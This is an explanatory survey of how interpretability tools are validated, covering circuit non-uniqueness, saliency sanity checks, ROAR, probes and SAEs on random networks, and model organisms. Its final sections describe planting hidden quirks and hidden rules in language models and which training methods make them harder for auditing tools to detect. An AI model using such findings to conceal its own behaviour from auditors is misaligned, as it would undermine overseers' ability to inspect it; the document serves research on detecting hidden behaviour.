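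In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check exhaustively. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues' summary, they trained the networks on Boolean functions, which map bits to bits, and enumerated the explanations that met current standards. They used two methods, finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and starting with an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, a single circuit allowed several interpretations, and several algorithms aligned with the same network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size.

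The alignments resemble the flexible maps that can fit any algorithm to a network, but the multiple circuits are a separate problem, because finding them requires no map. Circuit size may still be informative when a network has several minimal circuits. It is well defined if they are all the same size, as in the example with three copies. But minimal circuits can differ in size, since a network could compute the same result with one component or, by another route, with five.

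### Measuring explanations in bits

One response to having many valid explanations is to prefer the shortest. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose measuring explanations by their description length, as Voita and Titov did for probes. The cost of communicating what a model does is

L(model's behaviour) = L(explanation) + L(behaviour given the explanation)

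The length of an explanation measures its complexity, and a second term measures how much information is needed to correct its errors. Ordinary model selection minimises the sum of the two because it infers a pattern from noisy data. Gauderis and colleagues argue that this isn't necessary for a neural network, because we can read its workings exactly. Instead, they let the user set a limit on the error, then search for the shortest explanation within that limit.

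The framework separates a model's structure, meaning its parts and how they connect, from the functions those parts compute, so the structure can be redrawn without changing the model's behaviour. For example, one model uses the same tangled parts to classify animals and their colours. An equivalent version has one part for the animal and another for the colour, and each is much easier to describe. The framework also requires the explanation of each part to be accurate enough to reconstruct what that part does. This prevents an explanation from passing only because errors in different parts cancel out, which can happen with an ordinary faithfulness score because it measures only the final output.

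The number of components in a circuit does not measure how long an explanation of them would be. The models in Li and Subramani's study have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLPs, so identifying one takes about 8 to 10 bits. They have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, and identifying one takes about 18 bits, so a list of MLPs takes fewer bits than an equally long list of neurons. But an MLP contains thousands of neurons, and an accurate description of what it does is likely to be far longer than a description of one neuron. A circuit of 17 large components could therefore be a more complex explanation than a circuit of 200 neurons.

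Description length would put both circuits on the same scale, which a count of components can't do, but it would still depend on the observer. Gauderis and colleagues accept that an explanation's complexity depends on the interpreter's goals, background knowledge and abilities. For example, someone who already knows what an attention head does needs fewer words to describe a circuit made of attention heads. Gauderis and colleagues also let the user choose the permitted error and the relevant inputs.

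## How attribution methods are validated

Li and Subramani got very different circuits from two attribution methods, but the difference couldn't show which method had scored the components correctly. Researchers had met the same problem earlier with image classifiers, where an attribution method produces a saliency map, a picture of how much each pixel contributed to the network's decision. Nobody knows the correct map for a real network, so researchers had to judge the methods indirectly.

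### Two methods and one function

Let F(x) be a network's score for one class and xᵢ the value of pixel i. Gradient saliency gives the pixel the score

∂F/∂xᵢ

which describes the effect of a very small change. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out a weakness with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). It rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x accounts for the whole rise.

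Their own method is integrated gradients, which circuit researchers later used to score components. For an image, it multiplies each pixel's distance from a baseline x′, such as a black image, by the average gradient along the straight line from x′ to x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

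The baseline can change the result completely, as the function f(x, y) = xy shows. At the point (1, 1) it gives these attributions:

| Method | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

From (0, 0), both inputs rise together and the gradient for each grows from 0 to 1, averaging one half, so each gets half the credit. From (1, 0), x doesn't change, so y gets all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline where the output is close to zero, but this doesn't decide between the two baselines, because xy is zero at both. In images, the factor xᵢ − xᵢ′ means that a black pixel gets no credit when the baseline is a black image, even if the network recognises zebras by their black stripes.

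Sundararajan and colleagues justified their method with axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network or from the side effects of altering the image. One axiom, for example, requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. They also proved that, among methods that add up gradients along a fixed path from the baseline to the input, only the one that uses a straight line always gives equal credit to input features with interchangeable roles and equal values. The axioms support the choice of path, but the user still has to choose the baseline.

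### Randomising the weights or the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two experiments that don't require a known correct map for comparison. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, until all were random, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it fitted more than 95% of them. That network could do no better than chance on new images. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't be showing what the correctly trained network learned about how images relate to labels.

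The similarity of two maps was measured in four ways. Two of the measures rank the pixels by score and correlate the rankings, one with the signs of the scores and one without. The third is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and the fourth measures whether edges run in the same directions.

The plain gradient and GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as it works back through the network, failed the first test because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Its maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network. Such a method can't help find faults in a network's weights.

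Integrated gradients passed the randomisation test when the comparison kept the signs and failed when it ignored them. Suppose an image has two black pixels with a value of 0 and two brighter ones with values of 5 and 9, and we multiply each by a gradient of +1 or −1. If the trained network's map is (0, 0, 5, −9), a random network's map is (0, 0, ±5, ±9). The two maps are identical if we ignore the signs, but if we keep them, the rank correlation averages 0 over the four possible sign combinations. Adebayo and colleagues saw the same pattern in a large image classifier. The outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost immediately.

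Simple models explain why the outline survives. For a linear model with weights w, the gradient is w, so random weights give white noise. Integrated gradients multiply each weight by the pixel's distance from the baseline, which gives a noisy copy of the image. (Adebayo and colleagues derive half this value, but completeness shows that the factor of one half is a mistake.)

### When failing or passing means little

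A map may also stay the same because it was already correct. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the digit is the only thing in the image, so even a random network's map may highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) calls this confounding, because the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher uses to test the method.

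Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should attend to something that a random one wouldn't single out. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, one from each of two groups of classes, and labeled the pair by the photograph from the first group. For an espresso next to a baboon, the correct answer was "espresso". Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs in a random network but only the espresso in the trained one, so it passed, as did the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against, though here they knew where the relevant object was. Their result shows that guided backpropagation's maps can depend on what the network has learned, but on ordinary photographs the maps still failed to reflect large changes in the weights. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak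 to separate good methods from bad ones.

The similarity measure causes further trouble. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined SSIM, which contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two patches, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and so is the measured similarity, almost exactly. Low similarity counts as success, so a method that ignored the network and returned random static would get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks are known to resemble noise, which may explain part of the plain gradient's good result.

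Binder and colleagues also argue that a correct map should stay partly the same when layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, random layers above them can't either, and the lake's pixels should keep a score of zero. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a neuron receives two groups of activations through random weights. The groups have the same number of activations, but those in one are ten times as strong as those in the other. By their theorem, if the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's exceeds it only about 3% of the time. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomising the bypassed layer may barely alter the output, in which case the map should barely change either.

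These arguments help explain why two kinds of test give conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes shares of the output back through each layer, did worse than three gradient-based methods in randomisation tests. But when Binder and colleagues blurred the patches that each method rated most important, the network's score fell further with guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP than with the gradient-based methods. Some of these researchers had helped develop LRP, so they weren't neutral, but their argument about noise is a proof that readers can check. They recommend using randomisation only to test whether a map responds to the weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

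### Deleting pixels and retraining

One deletion test blurs the image patches that an attribution map rates highest. If the map is right, this should lower the network's performance more than blurring other patches would. But the blurred images look unlike anything in the training data, and the network may fail for that reason alone.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% on intact photographs to 0.5% on the altered ones. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Retraining therefore recovered 63 of the 76 points lost, so most of the loss came from unfamiliar images rather than missing information.

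ROAR (remove and retrain) uses each attribution method to rank the pixels, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% in both the training and test images, and trains new networks from scratch. It was first tried on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and the useless features were deliberately ranked highest. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, as though this ranking were a good one. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 useless features had been removed.

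On three photo datasets, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking at every level, and no better than an edge filter. Averaging the maps of 15 noisy copies of an image (SmoothGrad) didn't help, but squaring the 15 maps before averaging them, or taking their variance, did far better than the random ranking.

Squaring the attributions removes their signs, and even without averaging it raised the three basic methods slightly above random on ROAR. Removing the signs therefore improves integrated gradients' results on ROAR but worsens them on the randomisation test. Researchers who report that the method passed or failed need to say which version of the map they tested.

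Retraining avoids the problem of unfamiliar images, but the map describes the original network, not the retrained one. Suppose two features are exact copies and a network uses only the first. A correct attribution gives the first all the credit. If we delete it and retrain, the new network can use the copy instead, so accuracy doesn't drop. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy can hide important features, and test several levels of deletion so that a sudden drop in accuracy will reveal the redundancy.

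Neighbouring pixels are partly redundant in the same way. If a map's high scores are scattered, removing the highest-scoring pixels leaves enough pixels nearby for the new network to fill the gaps. If the map is smooth, whole regions are removed. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two most successful methods seemed to remove entire objects. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) tested the effect on a collection of small images and found that smoothing alone made its own method's maps do about as well on ROAR as those of the two leading methods. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and a related test called ROAD.

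Smoothing uses only the attribution map, so by the data-processing inequality it can't add information about the network. If smoothing raises the ROAR score, the score must depend on something besides how much the map reveals about the network. Part of the gap between the basic methods and the best ones may therefore be due to smoothness, though the finding that the basic methods do badly still stands.

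### Agreement between methods

Attribution methods often disagree, which limits how much agreement among them can help if no single test is reliable. Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed data scientists about what they count as disagreement and measured it for six methods. They also found that practitioners often resolve disagreements with ad hoc rules.

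Two attribution methods can disagree without either being faulty. Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with Shapley values, which change the inputs from their baseline values one at a time and average each input's effect over all possible orders. Their results differ for the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients use the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input. x₁ is the smaller number along that line, so it gets all the credit. With Shapley values, the output rises only when the second input is changed, whichever input that is, so each gets ½. In both cases the credit adds up to 1, the total change in the output, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

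Agreement between attribution methods does not show that a result is right either. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that, in ReLU networks without added constants and with a baseline of zero, one version of LRP and one version of DeepLIFT give exactly the same scores as multiplying the gradient by the input. If all three highlight the same pixels in such a network, that is only one piece of evidence. All three would also tend to reproduce the outline of the image when the weights are random.

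### What the impossibility results rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves that, for some common questions about a model, answers inferred from its attributions can be no better than random guesses. The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and Shapley values. A method is linear if its attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the two models' attributions. The models must also come from a class flexible enough for the output to change slope between the baseline and the input, as it can in neural networks.

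The difficulty appears even in functions of one variable. The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² both equal 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so any complete method must give x an attribution of 1 in both cases. But a small increase in x from 1 raises f and lowers g, because their slopes there are +1 and −1. Someone who knows only the attribution and the two outputs can't tell which way the output will move. For models with many inputs, the theorem also assumes that the method is linear.

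These conditions matter because *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* summarises the result more broadly, as showing that no attribution method meets intuitive requirements across broad classes of models. The plain gradient, which isn't complete, gives the right answer in this example. Linear models aren't flexible enough for the theorem to apply, since integrated gradients reveal the weight of any input that differs from its baseline. The theorem also leaves open whether real networks bend this way often enough to matter. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest choosing a specific question and then testing the model directly. In the example, raising x to 1.01 changes the output to 1.01 for f and to about 0.99 for g, so one extra evaluation is enough to distinguish them.

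### Tasks with planted answers

In an artificial task, a researcher can design the inputs so that removing a part has a clear meaning. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extended an earlier benchmark of computer-drawn birds made of parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. The true importance of part j is the drop in the model's output when it is missing:

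gⱼ = F(x) − F(x without part j)

The earlier benchmark's training data included birds with missing parts, so removing a part doesn't produce an unfamiliar image. The answer also describes what the model does, whether or not its predictions are right.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned images of birds into black-and-white silhouettes. They made time series by recording the distance from each silhouette's centre to points along its outline. They also made tables with three numerical features, where a feature's true importance was the drop in output when that feature decreased by one small step. They scored each attribution method by how much its distribution of importance overlapped with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. For silhouettes, they also measured how well each method separated important pixels from randomly chosen ones, where 0.5 is chance.

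| Method | Silhouettes: overlap | Silhouettes: separation | Time series: overlap | Tables: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.50 | not tested | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | 0.51 | not tested | 0.64 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.52 | not tested |

The last three methods alter parts of the input many times and estimate each part's importance from the outputs, without using gradients. No method did well on all three kinds of data. On silhouettes, LIME had the lowest overlap and the best separation. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that dividing the image into regions first kept LIME and KernelSHAP from crediting the background, but that both still gave the wrong importance to the parts of the bird. They suggest KernelSHAP failed on time series because it treated every moment as a separate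 feature, and perhaps also because they had simplified its reference data to save computing time.

The gradient's 0.98 on tables is less impressive than it looks because the definition of the true answer almost guarantees a match. For a small step h, the drop F(x) − F(x − h) is roughly h times the gradient. Integrated gradients instead measure the change from a baseline of zero. With the flat function from earlier, a small step down from x = 2 changes nothing, so the planted answer would be 0. Integrated gradients would give 1, which is also a correct description of the function.

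Removing a single part also misses redundancy, as it does in circuits. If the model can recognise a bird from either the beak or the tail alone, the benchmark gives both an importance of zero. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues present their results as a complement to tests on real data, because artificial tasks may lack the complexity of real ones.

### What counts as adequate for language models

Researchers haven't agreed on a standard test for attribution methods. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a 2026 review that found more than 400 metrics for evaluating explanations, and several studies that found many widely used metrics unreliable. Some tests for image classifiers also work poorly on language models. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 networks in all, which would take too much compute to do with a large language model. Randomising a single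 layer takes little compute, but transformers have skip connections around every module, so even a correct attribution may hardly change when one layer is randomised.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a procedure that fits language models better. Researchers should declare which questions an explanation is meant to answer, report its errors and their uncertainty, and compare it with explicit alternatives such as a randomised network. For example, an attribution score for an attention head could be a prediction of how much the model's preference for the right answer will fall when researchers replace the head's output with an average. They can then test the prediction on new text and check whether scores from a randomised network predict the fall just as well.

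Some of this validation is already common in work on circuits. The tests that Arora, Wu and colleagues ran on new sentences are good evidence that attribution scores predict the effect of replacing components with their averages. They are weaker evidence that the scores predict the effect of patching in activations from other prompts, because faithfulness depends on the type of ablation.

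## Testing instruments where the answer is known

Researchers could check attribution methods against a known answer on the drawings of birds because they had designed both the images and the training. They can test probes, SAEs and other instruments in a similar way. An untrained network has learned nothing, so an instrument meant to detect learning should find nothing in it. If researchers plant a structure in a network, such as by training it to have a hidden behaviour, a working instrument should find that structure.

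### Explanations as estimates

Researchers have trained probes on random networks since at least 2018 and found that the probes recover a lot of information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. It argues that an explanation of a network, such as a probe or a circuit, is an estimate inferred from a sample of inputs, much as a poll result is inferred from a sample of voters. Researchers usually report the explanation without the margin of error that a pollster would give.

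A reading may have nothing to do with training. To test this possibility, a researcher takes the reading T on the trained network, gives the network new random weights B times, and repeats the whole procedure each time, including the training of the probe. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks with a reading of at least T) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 random networks reaches T, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If seven do, p is 8/101, or about 0.08. Even 20 random networks can give a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test is practical for many instruments.

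The paper applied this test to three probing tasks. In the first, probes judged film reviews from BERT's activations. Every layer did much better than guessing, but no layer could be distinguished from 100 random versions of BERT, although the later layers came closer to being distinguishable. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks.

For the third task, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small Pythia model. The random versions kept the trained model's embeddings, the vectors it assigns to tokens before the first layer, and randomized only the layers above. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, which fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained model's final layers clearly beat the random ones. The paper takes this as confirmation that the model learns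 to encode space beyond what its embeddings contain. But random layers degrade the information they receive, so trained layers could beat them just by passing the embeddings on intact. To show that the trained layers add something, their score must also exceed that of the embeddings.

### When a random network deserves its score

A high score on a random network may be correct. A word's identity survives random layers, so a probe that uses it to find parts of speech there is detecting something real. The paper accepts this, and warns against concluding that BERT's other layers lack information about parts of speech. Random networks test the claim that training produced what the instrument found. Someone who only wants to know whether a detector will work on a model's activations doesn't need to make that claim.

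Other comparisons test other claims. Shuffling the labels shows whether the activations have any relation to the property, wherever it came from. The paper also suggests rotating a layer's activations at random. This works for a claim about single neurons, because a rotation mixes them together. It can't work for a linear probe, because if R is the rotation, then

(Rw) · (Rh) = w · h

so a probe with rotated weights makes exactly the same predictions as before. The trained network could never beat this alternative, however much it had learned.

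Beating a random network also doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits, which the paper presents as the deeper problem. It gives the example of a network with two redundant components, A and B, that each copy an input x of 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either component is 1, so when ablated components are set to 0, either one alone reproduces the output. Preferring smaller circuits doesn't decide between them, because A and B are interchangeable.

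More interventions help in this case. If x is 0 and we set A to 1, the output becomes 1. A circuit that contains only B predicts 0, because changing A has no effect in it. The same test with B rules out the circuit that contains only A, leaving the circuit with both. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidate circuits.

### SAEs on random transformers

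SAEs are harder to check than probes because they have no labels to predict. Researchers often judge them by whether a language model can explain their features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this measure on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on several versions of each model:

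- the trained model
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a model with new random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- a similar model that kept the trained embeddings
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of the embedding every time a token appeared

For each of 100 features per SAE, a language model read texts in which the feature was active and wrote a description of it. The model then read texts with certain tokens marked and judged, from the description, whether the marks showed where the feature was active.

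In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, and only the version with fresh noise stayed near chance. The trained and random networks were also much closer to each other than either was to the noise version on standard measures of how well an SAE reconstructs activations.

The noise version suggests that the random networks scored so well because a given token always starts from the same embedding in them. An SAE can therefore find a feature that is active on "bank" and nowhere else, and "the word *bank*" describes that feature accurately and scores highly. In the noise version, every occurrence of "bank" gets a new random vector, so no feature can track the word.

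Heap and colleagues therefore used entropy to measure how a feature's activity is spread over tokens. A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that is equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later features represent more abstract things. In the random models, it was usually lower and didn't rise like this. The noise version had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract. A feature that is active on many tokens and still easy to describe is better evidence of learning than a feature with only one of these properties.

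The overlap doesn't hold everywhere. In the smallest models, random networks had noticeably lower description scores, which agrees with earlier research on one-layer transformers. Another study found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, needn't be rare as many words are. They claim only that a high average score isn't evidence that SAEs have learned something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them.

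They also looked for the source of the structure that SAEs find in random networks. If an input x is a sum of a few directions from a large set, we can write it as x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

so the result is a sum of equally few directions from a new set. A random matrix thus preserves the sparse structure of its input. Random networks with nonlinear steps may go further. When Heap and colleagues passed structureless noise through a small random network, SAEs could represent the output almost as sparsely as the output from structured data. An SAE could therefore find sparse features that neither the text nor the training put there. Such features need not be easy to describe, though, and the near-chance scores of the noise version suggest that the describable ones come from the words. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect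 matters more in transformers.

### Random SAEs on trained transformers

We can also keep the language model trained and make part of the SAE random. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the feature's direction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with one of three restrictions. They fixed the decoder's directions at random values, let the directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points, or fixed the encoder's weights at random values, so that only each feature's activity threshold could be learned.

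They compared these SAEs with fully trained ones on several tests. For interpretability, a language model described each feature and another predicted from the description which of 100 texts would activate it. For sparse probing, a linear probe was used to detect a concept, such as the language of a text, from only the one or five most relevant features. For causal editing, they replaced some of the features active on "Paris" with those from "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The editing score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving the others unchanged.

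The abstract compares the random baselines with fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). These figures suggest that training hardly matters. But each is the score of whichever baseline did best on that test, as the full results for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma show:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Probing with five features | Causal editing |
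|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Directions kept near random ones | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No baseline matches the fully trained SAE on every test. The baseline with random directions comes close on probing with one feature but is much worse at editing. Korznikov and colleagues drew those directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations, so they aren't entirely random. When they drew directions evenly from the whole space instead, the probing score was 0.67.

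The SAE whose directions stayed near random ones did best on interpretability and editing, but it had considerable freedom to learn. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. A vector that satisfies this can be written as

0.8 × (starting direction) + 0.6 × (any perpendicular direction)

and so can have a similarity of 0.6 with almost any feature the SAE needs. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the permitted range of any starting point is practically zero. That is true, but a direction can move a long way towards a feature without reaching it, and the encoder was free to learn as well. The baseline's success shows that an SAE doesn't need precisely aligned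 directions to score well. It doesn't show that random directions are enough.

Raising the required similarity to 0.95 restricts this freedom, shrinking the perpendicular part from 0.6 to about 0.31. The editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64, while the explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69. The directions therefore don't have to move very far to score highly, although they still moved much further than chance would explain.

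Each measure had 30 comparisons, covering three layers, two SAE designs and five baselines (the random directions and random encoders each came in two versions). The fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30, and did significantly better on one-feature probing in 21 and on editing in 20. The remaining comparisons don't show that the SAEs and baselines perform equally, because with only three runs of each SAE, a real difference could easily miss significance.

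The editing test also leaves little room for trained SAEs to outscore random ones at two of the three layers, the exception being layer 12 of Gemma. An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, because the score is an average and the edit never changes the intended fact but always leaves the others alone. One baseline on Llama explained none of the variance and had a probing score at chance, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE of the same design. At layer 19 of Gemma, the fully trained SAEs scored about 0.51. Random SAEs nearly match trained ones at these two layers because the trained ones barely beat an SAE that doesn't work.

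The conclusions of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* became more cautious between versions. The February 2026 abstract concluded that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The abstract of the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, reports the same scores but concludes that current metrics are insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features. The evidence supports this narrower claim much better. A metric can't certify a trained SAE if a heavily restricted one scores almost as well, even if the trained one has learned more.

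### Recovering planted features

Korznikov and colleagues also built data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They set the SAEs' dictionary size and average number of active features to the correct values, and counted a feature as recovered if some dictionary entry had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

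When all features were equally common, two popular SAE designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. An SAE can reconstruct well without the right features because, with so many directions in so few dimensions, many different combinations of 20 directions produce nearly the same point.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. The same designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% and 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. Given how the frequencies were drawn, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity, so an SAE that finds those and little else can explain most of the variance.

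The abstract of the February version reported the 9% as a failure of SAEs in general. The conference version reports that three of four designs recovered 7–9%, while the fourth, TopK, recovered the features better. TopK keeps the k largest entries for each input, whereas BatchTopK chooses the largest entries across a whole batch. TopK's better recovery suggests that the other designs' low scores came at least partly from the designs themselves and not only from a lack of information in the data.

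On real activations, restricted versions of TopK came as close to the fully trained version as restricted versions of the other designs did to theirs. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success was an artefact of the simplified data. Their own argument allows another explanation: the tests on real activations can't detect whether an SAE has found the right features, and so would miss a real advantage for TopK. Results on a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features somewhat favour this second explanation. With 20 active entries, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest match was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other designs. Heap and colleagues also used TopK, so their results on random transformers don't come from one of the designs that failed here.

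Artificial data made by adding up independent feature directions has the structure that an SAE assumes. Real features may not have this structure, so recovering the artificial features doesn't show that the SAE would recover real ones. Failing such a test is more informative than passing it, because the SAE failed even though its assumption held.

### Planting a behaviour

Researchers can also use networks for which the answer is known. For example, they can compile a known program into a transformer's weights, which gives a known algorithm but not always a single correct circuit. They have also tested estimates of the local learning coefficient on deep linear networks, where they can calculate the true value. But both kinds of network differ a great deal from an ordinary language model.

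To get closer to ordinary models, researchers train existing language models to show an unusual behaviour. They call the results model organisms, after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. An instrument passes the test if someone who doesn't know the behaviour can identify it from the instrument's output.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked whether the result depends on how the behaviour was planted. They trained 61 models, based on two small language models with about a billion parameters each, to show one of three harmless quirks: treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military.

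They trained the finished model in six ways, using one of three kinds of data: conversations that display the quirk, documents that mention it indirectly, or pairs of answers in which the preferred one shows it. They used each kind with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. In the seventh method, integrated training, they repeated a stage of the model's original training with the quirk added to some of the data, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise by accident.

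A stronger quirk might be easier to find whatever the instrument, so they adjusted the training until all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often when the subject came up. With a few slightly weaker exceptions, the rates were within six percentage points of the rate for integrated training. They then tried four techniques:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
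- Steering adds the average difference between the altered and the original model's activations while the altered model writes, which may exaggerate the quirk enough for a reader to notice it.
- The logit lens converts activations at a middle layer into scores for possible next tokens, as if that layer were the last.
- The Jacobian lens does the same after correcting for changes in how later layers represent information.

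For all four, the main tests compared the altered model with the original one.

How easily each technique found the quirk varied widely with the training method, even though the quirks were equally strong. Integrated training usually gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for oracles and steering. Otherwise, the ranking of training methods changed with the quirk, the technique and the underlying model. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so these results probably aren't due to random variation between runs. But Szablewski and colleagues repeated the training only for the cake facts, which were hard to find anyway.

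Mixing in unrelated data didn't reliably hide the quirk either. Across eight comparisons with oracles, it substantially lowered the score in two, raised it in two and left it about the same in four. In earlier research, by contrast, even a small share of unrelated data made behaviours harder to find.

The clearest effect came from adding a step. Szablewski and colleagues used the altered models as teachers and trained ordinary models on their answers. The oracles identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases for models that had been trained directly, but only 16.3% for these students. The kind of teacher mattered too:

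| How the teacher learned the quirk | Oracle accuracy on its students |
|---|---|
| Example conversations | 28.9% |
| Documents | 21.7% |
| Preferred answers | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained models are easier to read partly because their training data is written in an unnatural style. A student model learns from its teacher's ordinary answers, so it may not pick up that style. If this is right, some of the success with directly trained models came from detecting the style of the training data rather than the behaviour.

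### When planting damages the model

Training a model on a narrow behaviour can also make the behaviour harder to find. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) checked whether altered models had kept their general abilities. In one pair from the previous study, both models showed the cake quirk at a rate of about 71%, but one answered ordinary questions normally while the other kept repeating itself. Quirk-related tokens appeared more often in the logit lens for the model that answered normally.

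Wang and colleagues then examined 80 models from another collection, Pando, each trained to follow a hidden rule when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. On a test of conversation quality, the published models averaged 85.7% of the original model's score. Wang and colleagues retrained each one on the same rule using pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which restored much of what it had lost. The more a model's general abilities improved, the more the logit lens tended to help an investigator recover its rule. Changes in the quality scores accounted for an additional 25% of the variance in how much the lens's results changed. Because each model kept the same rule, differences in rule difficulty can't explain this pattern directly.

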